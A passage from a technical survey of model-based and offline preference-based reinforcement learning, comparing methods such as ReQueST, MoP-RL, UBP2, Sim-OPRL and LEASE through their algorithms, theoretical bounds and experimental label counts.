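In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. In their three-dimensional game, the system had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the game to provide data for the dynamics model. Judging simulated clips to teach the system the reward took another 10 hours in total, so the dynamics model required 16 times as much human work as the reward.

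The judges drew *reward sketches*, curves that show how good each moment of a clip is. They drew 500 for random simulated trajectories and 200 for trajectories that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward. Performance seemed to level off after about 250 sketches.

ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average. A standard method without a dynamics model, trained on the true reward, collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Depending on the size of the arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors who slipped while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the trajectories with falls and retrained, the final policy was about as safe as before.

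With the original method's good, neutral and unsafe labels, the system barely managed to collect one apple consistently in this game. Only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Reward sketches avoided this problem because they also gave credit for getting closer to an apple. But a policy that maximised closeness would walk up to an apple and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues wrote a bonus by hand for eating it, which meant the reward didn't come entirely from human judgement.

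### Reusing the planner's discarded plans (MoP-RL)

MoP-RL, short for model-based preference-based reinforcement learning, replaces labels for single states with comparisons of whole trajectories. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), Liu, Datta and colleagues first collect transitions from the environment and train a neural network to predict how each action changes the state. The system collects these transitions by acting at random in the simplest task and by exploring with a bonus for unfamiliar states in the others.

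ReQueST runs a separate search for each query. MoP-RL gets its queries from the planning it has to do anyway, which uses the *cross-entropy method*:

1. The planner draws many random action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. The dynamics model predicts the states that would follow each sequence, and the reward model scores them, with a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. The planner keeps the sequences with the highest scores and fits a new normal distribution to them.
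4. It repeats these steps several times, carries out the first action of the final average sequence and starts planning again from the new state.

Planning normally discards most of the simulated trajectories. At one random moment in each training run, MoP-RL saves some from every round of planning, including poor ones from the early rounds. Early trajectories vary widely, while late ones resemble each other and show what the current reward model scores highest. If the coffee robot's reward model has learned only to reward speed, the robot will rush and spill coffee in the late trajectories, and comparing these with slower early ones can expose the mistake. MoP-RL then uses an ensemble of reward models to pick the pairs with the highest mutual information, which is the same quantity as OPRL's information gain.

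In MoP-RL, the person compares simulated clips at the end of a real training run, after the robot has already acted on the uncorrected reward model. The robot may therefore have caused a real spill before the person sees a simulated one.

### Comparisons from noisy demonstrations

MoP-RL can also train the reward model before asking any questions, if someone provides a few demonstrations. It adapts an idea from Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and then adds increasing amounts of noise to its actions. The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes behaviour worse, so it can rank the resulting trajectories without asking a person.

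In MoP-RL, the imitating policy takes a random action with probability ε at each step. A run with ε = 0.2 counts as better than one with ε = 0.6 from the same starting state, and every demonstration counts as better than every imitation. Ten runs, each at a different noise level, give 45 comparisons without human labelling. Liu and colleagues run the noisy policy inside the dynamics model, whereas the original method ran it in the environment, which could be slow and dangerous.

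These comparisons are easy to obtain, but they may all lack the same information. A noisy coffee robot is likely to be both slower and more prone to spilling than a careful one, so the person's own comparisons are still needed to determine whether speed or avoiding spills matters more.

### Fewer training runs with the same number of labels

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model. Both methods received the same number of labels on each task, so the results show whether MoP-RL needs less experience in the environment, not whether it needs fewer labels. In the table, "preparatory runs" are the runs each method made before it learned from comparisons.

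| Task | Labels | Method | Preparatory runs | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position known | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% success |
| Maze, position known | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| Maze, position known | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| Maze, position known | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Maze, position known | 60 | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
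| Maze, from images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Scratching an itch | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 reward |
| Scratching an itch | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 reward |

The demonstrations made a large difference. After 18 training runs in the simpler maze, MoP-RL succeeded every time with two demonstrations and never without them. In the image maze, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25% to 69%. These tests are small, though. Each success rate comes from 16 attempts, and each reward for itch scratching is an average of four.

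In the itch-scratching task, a robot arm had to touch the right spot on a person's arm with the right force. MoP-RL did better with 8 training runs than PEBBLE did with 100. Liu and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip after 5,000 preparatory runs, but their only evidence is one example of the learned movement.

A program answered all the comparisons without errors and skipped pairs whose true rewards were too close. Real people make mistakes, and they would have to judge the dynamics model's predictions, which may contain errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only noise-free synthetic labels, and list a user study as future work.

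### When the simulator pays for itself

Leaving out the runs used to train its dynamics model makes MoP-RL look far more efficient than it is for a single user. In the simpler maze it needed 1,030 runs in total, 1,000 of them to train that model, while PEBBLE needed 350. Liu and colleagues point out that a dynamics model can serve many users, because the way a robot moves does not depend on what anyone wants. They do not calculate how many users would justify the extra runs, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

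PEBBLE's preparatory exploration doesn't depend on the user either, so a fair calculation reuses both preparatory phases. For *n* users, the two methods need the same number of runs when

1,000 + 30*n* = 150 + 200*n*

MoP-RL and PEBBLE both need 1,150 runs at *n* = 5 users, so MoP-RL saves runs only from the sixth user onwards. With ten users, it needs 1,300 runs and PEBBLE needs 2,150. If each user provides two demonstrations, MoP-RL needs 18 training runs per user and slightly fewer runs in total than PEBBLE at five users, not counting the effort of giving the demonstrations.

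For itch scratching, the same calculation gives a break-even point between 25 and 26 users, although MoP-RL also achieved a better result on that task. In the image maze, MoP-RL is ahead from the first user because PEBBLE never succeeded.

The estimate gives the same weight to a preparatory run as to a training run, which may not be right in practice. An organisation that already has suitable recordings could train the dynamics model without any new runs. But a robot exploring at random near a person's arm might be more dangerous than one following a plan. The number of labels doesn't affect the break-even point, because each new user of the simpler maze answers 60 comparisons with either method.

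### Letting the person drive the simulator

Both ReQueST and MoP-RL repeat a cycle in which the program generates trajectories, the person judges them, and the reward model trains on those judgements. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, argue that this cycle takes too much computing time and keeps the person waiting. In their method, DROPJ, the person instead drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately includes some dangerous driving. The program then cuts these drives into segments and pairs them at random, and the person compares the two segments in each pair.

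In DROPJ, the person also gives a reason for their preference. They first say whether each segment is safe, and compare the two on other qualities only if both are. If exactly one is safe, it is automatically preferred, with a label of, for example, 1. If both are safe, the better one gets a weaker label of 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reward model gives the better segment a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, so the reward model can end up penalising an unsafe action more than a slow one.

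Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that such labels make the reward model prioritise safety, in the sense that safety labels affect uncertain predictions more than other labels do. The proof does not guarantee a safe policy, because many weak labels for speed could still outweigh a few strong ones for safety. In the simplest version, two unsafe segments also count as equal, even if one car touches the grass briefly and the other stays on it.

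Real users tested the method in the racing game and in a harder version with potholes and other cars. Letting them drive the simulator greatly reduced the computing time and sometimes improved the final driving. When users gave reasons, the driving could become much safer, though performance or another aspect of safety sometimes got worse. The researchers needed real users because the game's own reward function does not apply to the simulator's predicted states. This is a disadvantage of simulated queries for research, since a synthetic labeller is much cheaper than a group of volunteers.

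### Planning towards uncertainty (UBP2)

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, which collects no data beforehand and trains ensembles of dynamics, reward and value models while the system acts. It plans with the cross-entropy method, as MoP-RL does, and refines 512 action sequences over six rounds.

The planner adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward at each step:

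optimistic reward = predicted reward + λᵣ × reward uncertainty + λ_d × dynamics uncertainty

It also adds the estimated value of the last state in the plan, with a similar bonus. These bonuses have the opposite effect to MOPO's penalty, which ranked an unrecorded shortcut just below a familiar route when λ = 1. With a bonus of the same size, the shortcut scores 10 + 4 = 14 and the familiar route 7 + 0.5 = 7.5, so the planner tries the shortcut. UBP2 can use such optimistic scores because, unlike an offline system, it gets new data that shows when an estimate was wrong.

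UBP2 also uses optimism to choose which pairs to compare. Each reward model predicts the chance that the first segment of a pair will be preferred, and the pair's score is the average of these predictions plus their spread. UBP2 ranks candidate pairs from across all stored behaviour, rather than from a small batch, and selects the highest-scoring ones for labelling.

This rule can rank an easy question above an informative one. If every reward model gives the first segment a 99% chance of being preferred, the pair scores 0.99. If half the models give it 95% and the other half 5%, the average is 0.5 and the spread 0.45, so the pair scores only 0.95, although its answer would reveal more. The score also depends only on the difference between the two segments, so a pair of bad segments can rank highly if one is much worse than the other.

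Even so, the rule seems to work. UBP2 averaged a success rate of 76.1% over the course of training on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. This fell to 69.3% without the optimistic choice of pairs, and to 62.6% without any of the optimistic parts. Two methods without a dynamics model, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, reached 60.8% and 61.6%. About half of UBP2's advantage over the version without any optimistic parts came from two tasks, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer.

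Removing the bonus for reward uncertainty lowered the average by only 0.6 points, while removing the bonus for dynamics uncertainty lowered it by 6.3. UBP2 therefore seems to benefit more from exploring how the environment works than from planning towards behaviour whose reward is unclear.

Nabail and colleagues also tried turning the bonus into a penalty after training, to make the system more cautious. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%, and at pressing a coffee machine's button from 86.2% to 51.0%. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but not a reliable measure of risk. UBP2 also performed worse than methods without a dynamics model when the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, using images as input.

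UBP2 used far more than a handful of labels, from 500 comparisons for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail, all answered by a program. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, a person would take 8 to 14 hours to answer the hammering comparisons, and even with that many, UBP2 averaged 29.9% success on the task. Nabail and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as the system completes more training runs, but they assume well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and do not say how many comparisons it takes to get them.

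UBP2's planner simulates trajectories, but UBP2 collects preferences only on segments that the robot has already carried out. MoP-RL collects preferences on simulated trajectories, but it also acts in the environment throughout training. Both methods are therefore model-based but not fully offline. UBP2 took a million steps in the environment for each robot-arm task.

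## Choosing simulated comparisons without leaving the data (Sim-OPRL)

Sim-OPRL (Simulated Offline Preference-based Reward Learning) learns from recorded behaviour and comparisons, without acting in the environment. It collects comparisons of behaviour simulated by a dynamics model, whereas OPRL collects comparisons of recorded segments. Pace and colleagues designed it for settings such as intensive care, where a hospital may have years of records but can't try out a treatment policy on patients.

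ReQueST also collected judgements on simulated behaviour before the system acted, but it searched for individual trajectories that looked informative. Sim-OPRL instead trains policies that could still be the best, and penalises them for relying on parts of the simulator that the recordings do not support.

### How the program picks a pair

1. The program trains five dynamics models on the recordings, each on a different random sample. For any state and action, the dynamics uncertainty u_T is the largest difference between two models' predictions, multiplied by the highest possible reward.
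2. The program also keeps five reward models and trains one policy for each inside the learned simulator. Each policy maximises its own model's reward minus λ_T × u_T.
3. It simulates ten trajectories with each policy. Among pairs from different policies, it picks the pair for which the reward models' predicted answers lie furthest apart.
4. A person compares the two trajectories. The program refits the reward models to all the answers so far and returns to step 2 until the labels run out.
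5. It trains the final policy in the simulator on

average predicted reward − λ_R × u_R − λ_T × u_T

Here u_R is the largest difference between any two reward models' scores. In practice, the program picks several pairs before it refits the models, to save computing time.

Suppose two of the coffee robot's reward models mostly reward speed and three mostly reward not spilling. The first two produce policies that rush, and the other three produce careful ones. If the five models give a rushed delivery a 90%, 85%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being preferred to a careful one, their predictions span 80 percentage points, and the answer will be strong evidence against some of the models. Like OPRIDE, Sim-OPRL aims to avoid asking about behaviour that a good policy would never choose.

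While collecting preferences, Sim-OPRL is optimistic about reward, so it keeps a policy as a candidate if at least one reward model ranks it first. It asks about pairs on which the models disagree, because an answer can settle the disagreement.

Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about dynamics because a person's preferences can't show how the environment behaves. If the recordings contain no corner taken at full speed, comparing two simulated runs that take one only shows which of the simulator's guesses the person prefers. The final policy would have to avoid taking the corner at full speed anyway, so the label would be wasted.

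Once the labels have run out, no new data can correct errors in the learned reward or the dynamics model. Sim-OPRL therefore penalizes uncertainty in both when it optimizes the final policy.

### Pessimism when the labels are fixed

The theory behind these penalties comes from work on fixed sets of comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. It shows that minimizing cross-entropy loss recovers the weights in the directions that the comparisons cover. Yet for some problems, a policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons, n. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

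Suppose option A beats option B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, while option C is compared with B only once and wins by luck. The loss on that one answer keeps falling as C's score rises, so fitting pushes C's score as high as the model allows. Further comparisons of A and B never correct the mistake. A pessimistic method judges C by its lowest plausible score, which is poor after a single comparison.

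Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to general reward functions, including neural networks, and to unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that explains the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies: minimum over plausible rewards of (policy's average score − reference score)

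The reference score is the average score of a fixed set of trajectories, such as the recorded ones. FREEHAND subtracts it because comparisons only give information about differences between scores. Without this subtraction, a reward function that lowered every score by 100 would look like the worst case for every policy, even though it would predict the same preferences.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that learning from comparisons can require much better coverage than learning from numerical rewards. If rewards are visible at every step, the recordings only need to contain each step of a good policy somewhere, but with comparisons of whole trajectories, they may have to contain the good trajectories themselves. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the recorded policy picks the best action half the time at each one. The best policy takes each correct action only twice as often as the recorded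 policy, but produces the fully correct trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

FREEHAND's search for the worst case is computationally hard in general, although Zhan and colleagues suggest a feasible approximation that uses penalties. Both FREEHAND and the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues learn from a given set of comparisons and have no procedure for choosing new ones.

### Coverage and the two theorems

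Pace and colleagues ask how much better a method can do if it chooses its questions. They bound the *shortfall*, the difference in expected total reward between the best possible policy and the learned one. For OPRL, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ H R_max C_T √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2 α κ C_R √(c_R L_R / N_p)

and for Sim-OPRL,

shortfall ≤ H R_max C_T √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2 κ √(c_R L_R / N_p)

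The first term in each bound is the error from learning the dynamics from N_o recorded transitions, and the second is the error from learning the reward from N_p labels. H is the number of steps in a trajectory, R_max is the highest possible total reward, and c_T and c_R are constants. L_T and L_R are logarithmic terms that grow with the variety of dynamics and reward functions considered. The factor α is 1 if OPRL picks pairs at random and at most 1 if it picks the most uncertain ones.

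C_T and C_R are the *coverage coefficients*, and larger values mean worse coverage. C_T compares how wrong a candidate simulator is where the best policy goes with how wrong it is on the recordings:

C_T = largest value, over candidate simulators, of (average error under the best policy) / (root-mean-square error on the recordings)

Suppose the coffee robot's best policy spends 20% of its time on sharp corners, which make up 1% of the recordings. A candidate simulator has an error of size *e* on these corners and none elsewhere. Its average error under the best policy is 0.2*e*, and its root-mean-square error on the recordings is √0.01 × *e* = 0.1*e*, so the ratio of the first to the second is 2. If sharp corners make up 0.01% of the recordings, the ratio is 20. If the recordings contain no sharp corners, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

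C_R is a similar ratio for the reward. Its numerator is the average spread in the predicted answers when one trajectory comes from the best policy and the other from a reference set. Its denominator is the average spread when both come from the recordings. If these spreads are 0.6 and 0.1, C_R is 6, and OPRL with random pairs would need 6² = 36 times as many labels as Sim-OPRL to make the second terms equal.

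The bound for Sim-OPRL does not include C_R. The candidate policies should include the best policy anyone could learn from the recordings if they knew the true reward. Sim-OPRL asks about the two candidates whose comparison is least certain, so its uncertainty about that pair is at least as large as its uncertainty about the best policy. Answers that reduce uncertainty about the pairs it asks about must therefore also reduce uncertainty about the best policy. C_T remains in the bound because simulating a question adds no information about the dynamics.

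The Star MDP, a toy problem with five states, shows why recorded pairs can be uninformative. Its recordings follow two routes, which we can write as start → hub → pit and pit → hub → exit, where the pit has a negative reward. In the simplest case, where each state contributes its reward once, the difference between the two scores is

(start + hub + pit) − (pit + hub + exit) = start − exit

The pit's reward cancels out, so the answer gives no information about it. The simulator can join the beginning of one route to the end of the other to make start → hub → exit. Comparing this route with start → hub → pit gives a reward difference of exit − pit, which is what the system needs to learn.

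According to the theorems' bounds, simulated questions may bring no benefit if the recordings are already varied and good, because α C_R could then be close to 1 or even below it.

A step in the published proofs also seems unjustified. It infers that because each plausible reward function has a small average error on the pairs, the largest disagreement among these functions is also small on average. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 100 reward functions, each completely wrong about a different pair and right about the rest. Every function has an average error of 0.01, but some function is wrong about each pair, so the largest disagreement averages 1. A correct bound may need an extra factor that accounts for the variety of reward functions.

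The factor κ also makes the bounds useless for predicting actual label counts. It is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope, so it is large if some answers are nearly certain:

κ = 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max)

κ is 9.5 when R_max = 2 and 150 when R_max = 5. The number of labels grows with κ², so raising R_max from 2 to 5 multiplies that number by about 250. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a similar exponential factor in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The theorems are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how many labels to collect.

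### Trading recordings for labels

Let ε be the shortfall a user will accept, and let ε_T be the shortfall that would remain because of the dynamics even if the reward were known exactly. Labels can only reduce the rest, so the bound for Sim-OPRL implies that the number needed grows in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

With a target of ε = 20, a dynamics error of 10 leaves 10 points for errors in the reward. If the dynamics error rises to 15, only 5 points remain, and reaching the target requires (10/5)² = 4 times as many labels. A dynamics error of 19 leaves 1 point and requires 100 times as many labels as an error of 10.

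ε_T shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N_o as the number of recordings grows. The table shows how this affects a user who would need 100 labels at ε_T = 15. It treats the bounds as exact and ignores the logarithmic terms.

| Dynamics error | Recordings, relative to the first row | Points left for reward errors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
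| 0 | unlimited | 20 | 6 |

Slightly more than doubling the number of recordings saves 75 labels, but quadrupling that larger number saves only 14 more. Beyond that point, a person's time is probably better spent answering questions than collecting recordings.

Errors in the dynamics and reward models can cancel, though not reliably, so the dynamics error is not a strict lower bound on the policy's error. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. The simulator's estimate for the better action is so uncertain that a pessimistic policy rejects that action even when given the true reward. When the reward is uncertain too, both actions look equally bad, and the policy may happen to choose the better one.

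### Labels needed in five simulated tasks

Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Alongside OPRL, they included PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), which *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) introduced with a theoretical guarantee. PbOP also compares policies that could still be the best one, but it runs them in the real environment and uses the results to improve its dynamics model. It therefore shows how many labels a system could save if it could act in that environment.

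The original PbOP has to compare every possible pair of policies, which is infeasible. Pace and colleagues instead used one policy per reward model, as in Sim-OPRL, and acknowledged that the original guarantee may no longer hold. The table gives average label counts over six runs.

| Task | Recordings | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (acts in the environment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
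| Star MDP | 40 trajectories | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 150 trajectories | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid, four-room maze | standard dataset | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 1 million transitions | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 10,000 trajectories | – | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Choosing pairs at random apparently never reached the target in the sepsis simulation. A program labelled every pair in these experiments by looking up the true reward, so the counts show how many labels would be needed from an ideal labeller.

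Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels than OPRL on every task. Compared with OPRL using uncertain pairs, it needed 87% fewer on the Star MDP and 65% fewer in the sepsis simulation, but only 23% to 30% fewer on the other three tasks. On those three, switching OPRL from random to uncertain pairs saved more labels (34% to 42%) than then switching to Sim-OPRL. On the Star MDP, recorded pairs are bound to do badly because the pit appears in every recording.

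Pace and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving OPRL the same dynamics models, reward models and penalties as Sim-OPRL, so the methods differ only in how they choose questions. But to save computing time, OPRL picked each question from 45 candidate pairs, while Sim-OPRL's five policies, with ten simulated trajectories each, provide up to 1,000 pairs from different policies. Some of Sim-OPRL's advantage may come from having more pairs to choose from, and a test with equal numbers of candidates would show whether it does.

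The smallest counts are also less precise than they look, because the program collected labels in batches. On the Star MDP each batch had four questions, so four labels are a single batch, chosen before the program had any answers. In the sepsis simulation each batch had 100 questions. PbOP's average of 75 is less than one batch, which suggests that the researchers interpolated between batches.

Staying offline can require more labels. In the sepsis simulation, Sim-OPRL needed three times as many as PbOP, but PbOP got its labels by trying out uncertain treatments, which a hospital has to avoid.

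### Pessimism and the quality of the recordings

Pace and colleagues removed parts of Sim-OPRL and tested it on the Star MDP. The final policy did worse without its penalties for uncertainty. Performance also fell when the program ignored dynamics uncertainty while simulating its questions, as an online method such as PbOP would if simply moved into a learned simulator. Choosing any two candidate policies instead of the two that disagreed most also did worse. However, the Star MDP contains a state that the recordings never reach, so pessimism about the dynamics should help on this problem.

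As the theory predicts, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed few labels to reach the target when there were many recordings, but many more when recordings were scarce.

On the Star MDP, both methods needed the fewest labels when the recorded policy was close to optimal, but recordings of an optimal policy made the reward harder to learn. An optimal policy repeats the same sequence of states and actions, so the recordings contain nothing to compare it with. Recordings of intermediate quality gave the most accurate models, but not necessarily the best policy, because accuracy matters most in the states a good policy visits.

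The same trend holds on the cheetah, a harder task. The medium recordings come from a mediocre policy, and the medium-expert ones add runs by an expert. Each cell gives the number of labels needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, followed by the score with 30 labels.

| Cheetah recordings | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 108; scores 17 | 71; scores 47 | 50; scores 49 |
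| Medium | 63; scores 43 | 49; scores 63 | 36; scores 69 |
| Medium-expert | 47; scores 57 | 45; scores 72 | 30; scores 80 |

In some cases, using better recordings saved more labels than choosing better comparisons. OPRL with random pairs needed 47 labels on the best recordings, while Sim-OPRL needed 50 on the worst. With 30 labels, Sim-OPRL was only two to eight points ahead of OPRL with uncertain pairs, and the confidence intervals overlap.

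These tables include no run without labels, so the survival instinct of offline algorithms may explain part of the scores, especially on the better recordings.

### Assumptions that may fail

The guarantee for Sim-OPRL assumes *realisability*, meaning that the system can represent the true reward, the true dynamics and the best policy. It also assumes that the reward for a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. If a customer forgives one spill but refuses to come back after two, no fixed score per spill can describe that preference, and more labels will not correct the error.

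Sim-OPRL also assumes that its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. In the theory, the set of plausible functions contains the true one with high probability. The practical version replaces this set with five neural networks, whose predictions can agree and still be wrong. Pace and colleagues note that the theoretically correct margins cannot be estimated, so they set the penalty weights by hand, using λ_T = 0.5 and λ_R = 0.1 on the two smallest tasks and 1 for both in the sepsis simulation. A user who can't act in the environment has no direct way to check whether such values are right.

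The third assumption is that people can judge simulated behaviour as well as a program can. A sepsis trajectory has up to 20 steps, each with a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and the policy can give antibiotics, vasopressors or ventilation. The program only had to check whether the simulated patient survived, because the true reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. A clinician might weigh side effects, distrust a recovery with no visible cause, or favour the treatment they would have chosen. A dynamics model can also produce patients whose vital signs make no physiological sense.

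The sepsis reward also makes many questions uninformative. Two surviving patients have the same score, so either answer is equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model. Sim-OPRL mainly compares policies it estimates to be good, and good policies keep most patients alive, which may be one reason it needed hundreds of labels. At one minute per comparison, its 225 labels would take a clinician almost four hours, and OPRL's 642 would take nearly eleven.

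A hospital could ask outside experts about simulated patients without showing them any real patient's record, although it would still need real records to train the simulator.

### Guarantees without explicit uncertainty sets

Later theory tries to remove some of these conditions. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that both FREEHAND and Sim-OPRL need calculations over sets of plausible functions that are intractable for general function classes. This criticism applies to the version of Sim-OPRL in the theorems. The version in the experiments uses ensembles, which make it easy to run, but the theorems don't strictly apply to it.

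APPO implements pessimism as a game between a policy and a reward model. Training pushes the policy to score higher than the recorded behaviour, and the reward model to lower the policy's score relative to that behaviour. The reward model incurs a penalty for departing from the reward fitted to the comparisons, measured on pairs of recorded trajectories. It can therefore lower the score of unfamiliar behaviour with little penalty, but has to stay close to the fitted reward on behaviour like that in the recordings. The practical version needs no dynamics model, because it uses the recorded next states.

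APPO's guarantee requires the recordings to cover whole trajectories of the best policy, and the number of labels it needs grows with the square of the coefficient that measures this coverage. APPO is easier to compute than FREEHAND, but its need for unlabelled data grows faster as the acceptable shortfall shrinks. Halving that shortfall requires 4 times as many labels for both methods, but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories for APPO and 4 times as many for FREEHAND.

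Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels on random pairs. Its average success rate was 54% with 500 labels and 56% with 1,000. A standard offline algorithm with an ordinary reward model reached 49% and 51%. The differences on individual tasks were much larger and went in both directions. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall and the standard method in less than 1%, but on sweeping APPO succeeded in 27% and the standard method in 87%. APPO does not choose its questions, so these results provide little evidence about how few labels would suffice if it did.

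### When the recordings come from an expert

Sim-OPRL had trouble with perfect recordings because it does not assume that they are perfect. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses BRIDGE, an algorithm that does. BRIDGE first learns a policy by imitating expert demonstrations. It then defines a set of policies close to that one, which should contain the expert's policy, and uses comparisons to search for the best policy in the set.

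The radius of the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, so more demonstrations leave less for the comparisons to decide. Macuglia and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total reward lost along the way compared with always using the best policy. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds of comparison is at most

√T × √(ln(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n γ)

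Here γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. For T = 100 and γ = 0.01, the two terms add up to about 18 with 100 demonstrations and 2 with 10,000. The bound becomes weak if the expert visits rare but important states, as a doctor treating emergencies would.

BRIDGE continues to learn online after the imitation phase, so it is not an offline method. It also assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal expert and that the trajectory features that matter to the person are known in advance. Imitation alone works well given enough optimal demonstrations, so the comparisons are most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

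### What comparisons of whole trajectories can reveal

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much a learner loses when it sees one judgement per trajectory instead of a reward at every step. They first study a numerical label for each trajectory, whose average equals the total reward. With good coverage, the number of trajectories needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as

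H⁴ / ε²

They prove that this many are sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, and that some problems require this many. With rewards at every step, the known lower bound grows as H³/ε². Doubling the length of a task from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the requirement by 16, compared with 8 when there are rewards at every step. The hardest example has only two actions and completely predictable dynamics, so the extra requirement comes from having to work out which steps contributed to the total reward.

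Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, also works with comparisons, and its guarantee has the same leading dependence on H and ε, multiplied by constants from the Bradley–Terry model. They do not prove a matching lower bound for comparisons. The guarantee requires the recordings to cover only the individual steps of the best policy. In the 20-step example, the relevant coefficient would be 2 instead of about a million.

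This seems to conflict with the lower bounds of Zhan and colleagues, probably because they allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, while Ren and Xie assume that it is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also assume that their value functions can represent the result of every update the algorithm makes. Sim-OPRL too assumes that the reward is a sum over steps, so recorded comparisons may be less of a handicap in its setting than the argument about coverage suggests. That would fit the modest savings on Gridworld, MiniGrid and the cheetah.

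The result is very different if the reward is not a sum over steps. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct, and the recorded policy chooses at random between a right and a wrong action. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the labels don't distinguish one failure from another. Ren and Xie prove that for such objectives, any offline method may need a number of trajectories that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, their bound requires more than 262,000 labelled trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth, even though the recordings cover each step well.

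## Errors in simulated data and their correction (LEASE and RENEW)

Sim-OPRL has a person judge its simulated trajectories. Labelling them automatically would save more of the person's time, but some of the labels would be wrong. The dynamics model that generates the trajectories can also predict events that could never happen. LEASE generates simulated segments, labels them automatically and tries to filter out the wrong labels. RENEW has a labeller compare simulated events by how realistic they are, and uses the answers to correct the dynamics model.

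### Letting the reward model answer (LEASE)

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, start with recordings that contain no rewards and with 100 comparisons. (They are not the group behind MoP-RL.) The reward model then labels further pairs, and each of its answers is a *pseudo-label*:

1. The program trains seven dynamics models on the recordings and keeps the best five. It fits three reward models to the 100 comparisons.
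2. It begins to train a policy on the recordings, using the learned reward. At regular intervals, the current policy acts inside the dynamics model and produces new pairs of segments.
3. The reward models predict the answer for each new pair. The pseudo-label favours whichever segment has an average predicted chance above 50%.
4. The program discards pairs on which the reward models are unsure or disagree.
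5. It retrains the reward models on the 100 real labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, and policy training continues with the new reward.

Pseudo-labels add no information about the person, because they all come from the same 100 answers. At best, they apply what the reward model has learned to behaviour that the labelled pairs do not include.

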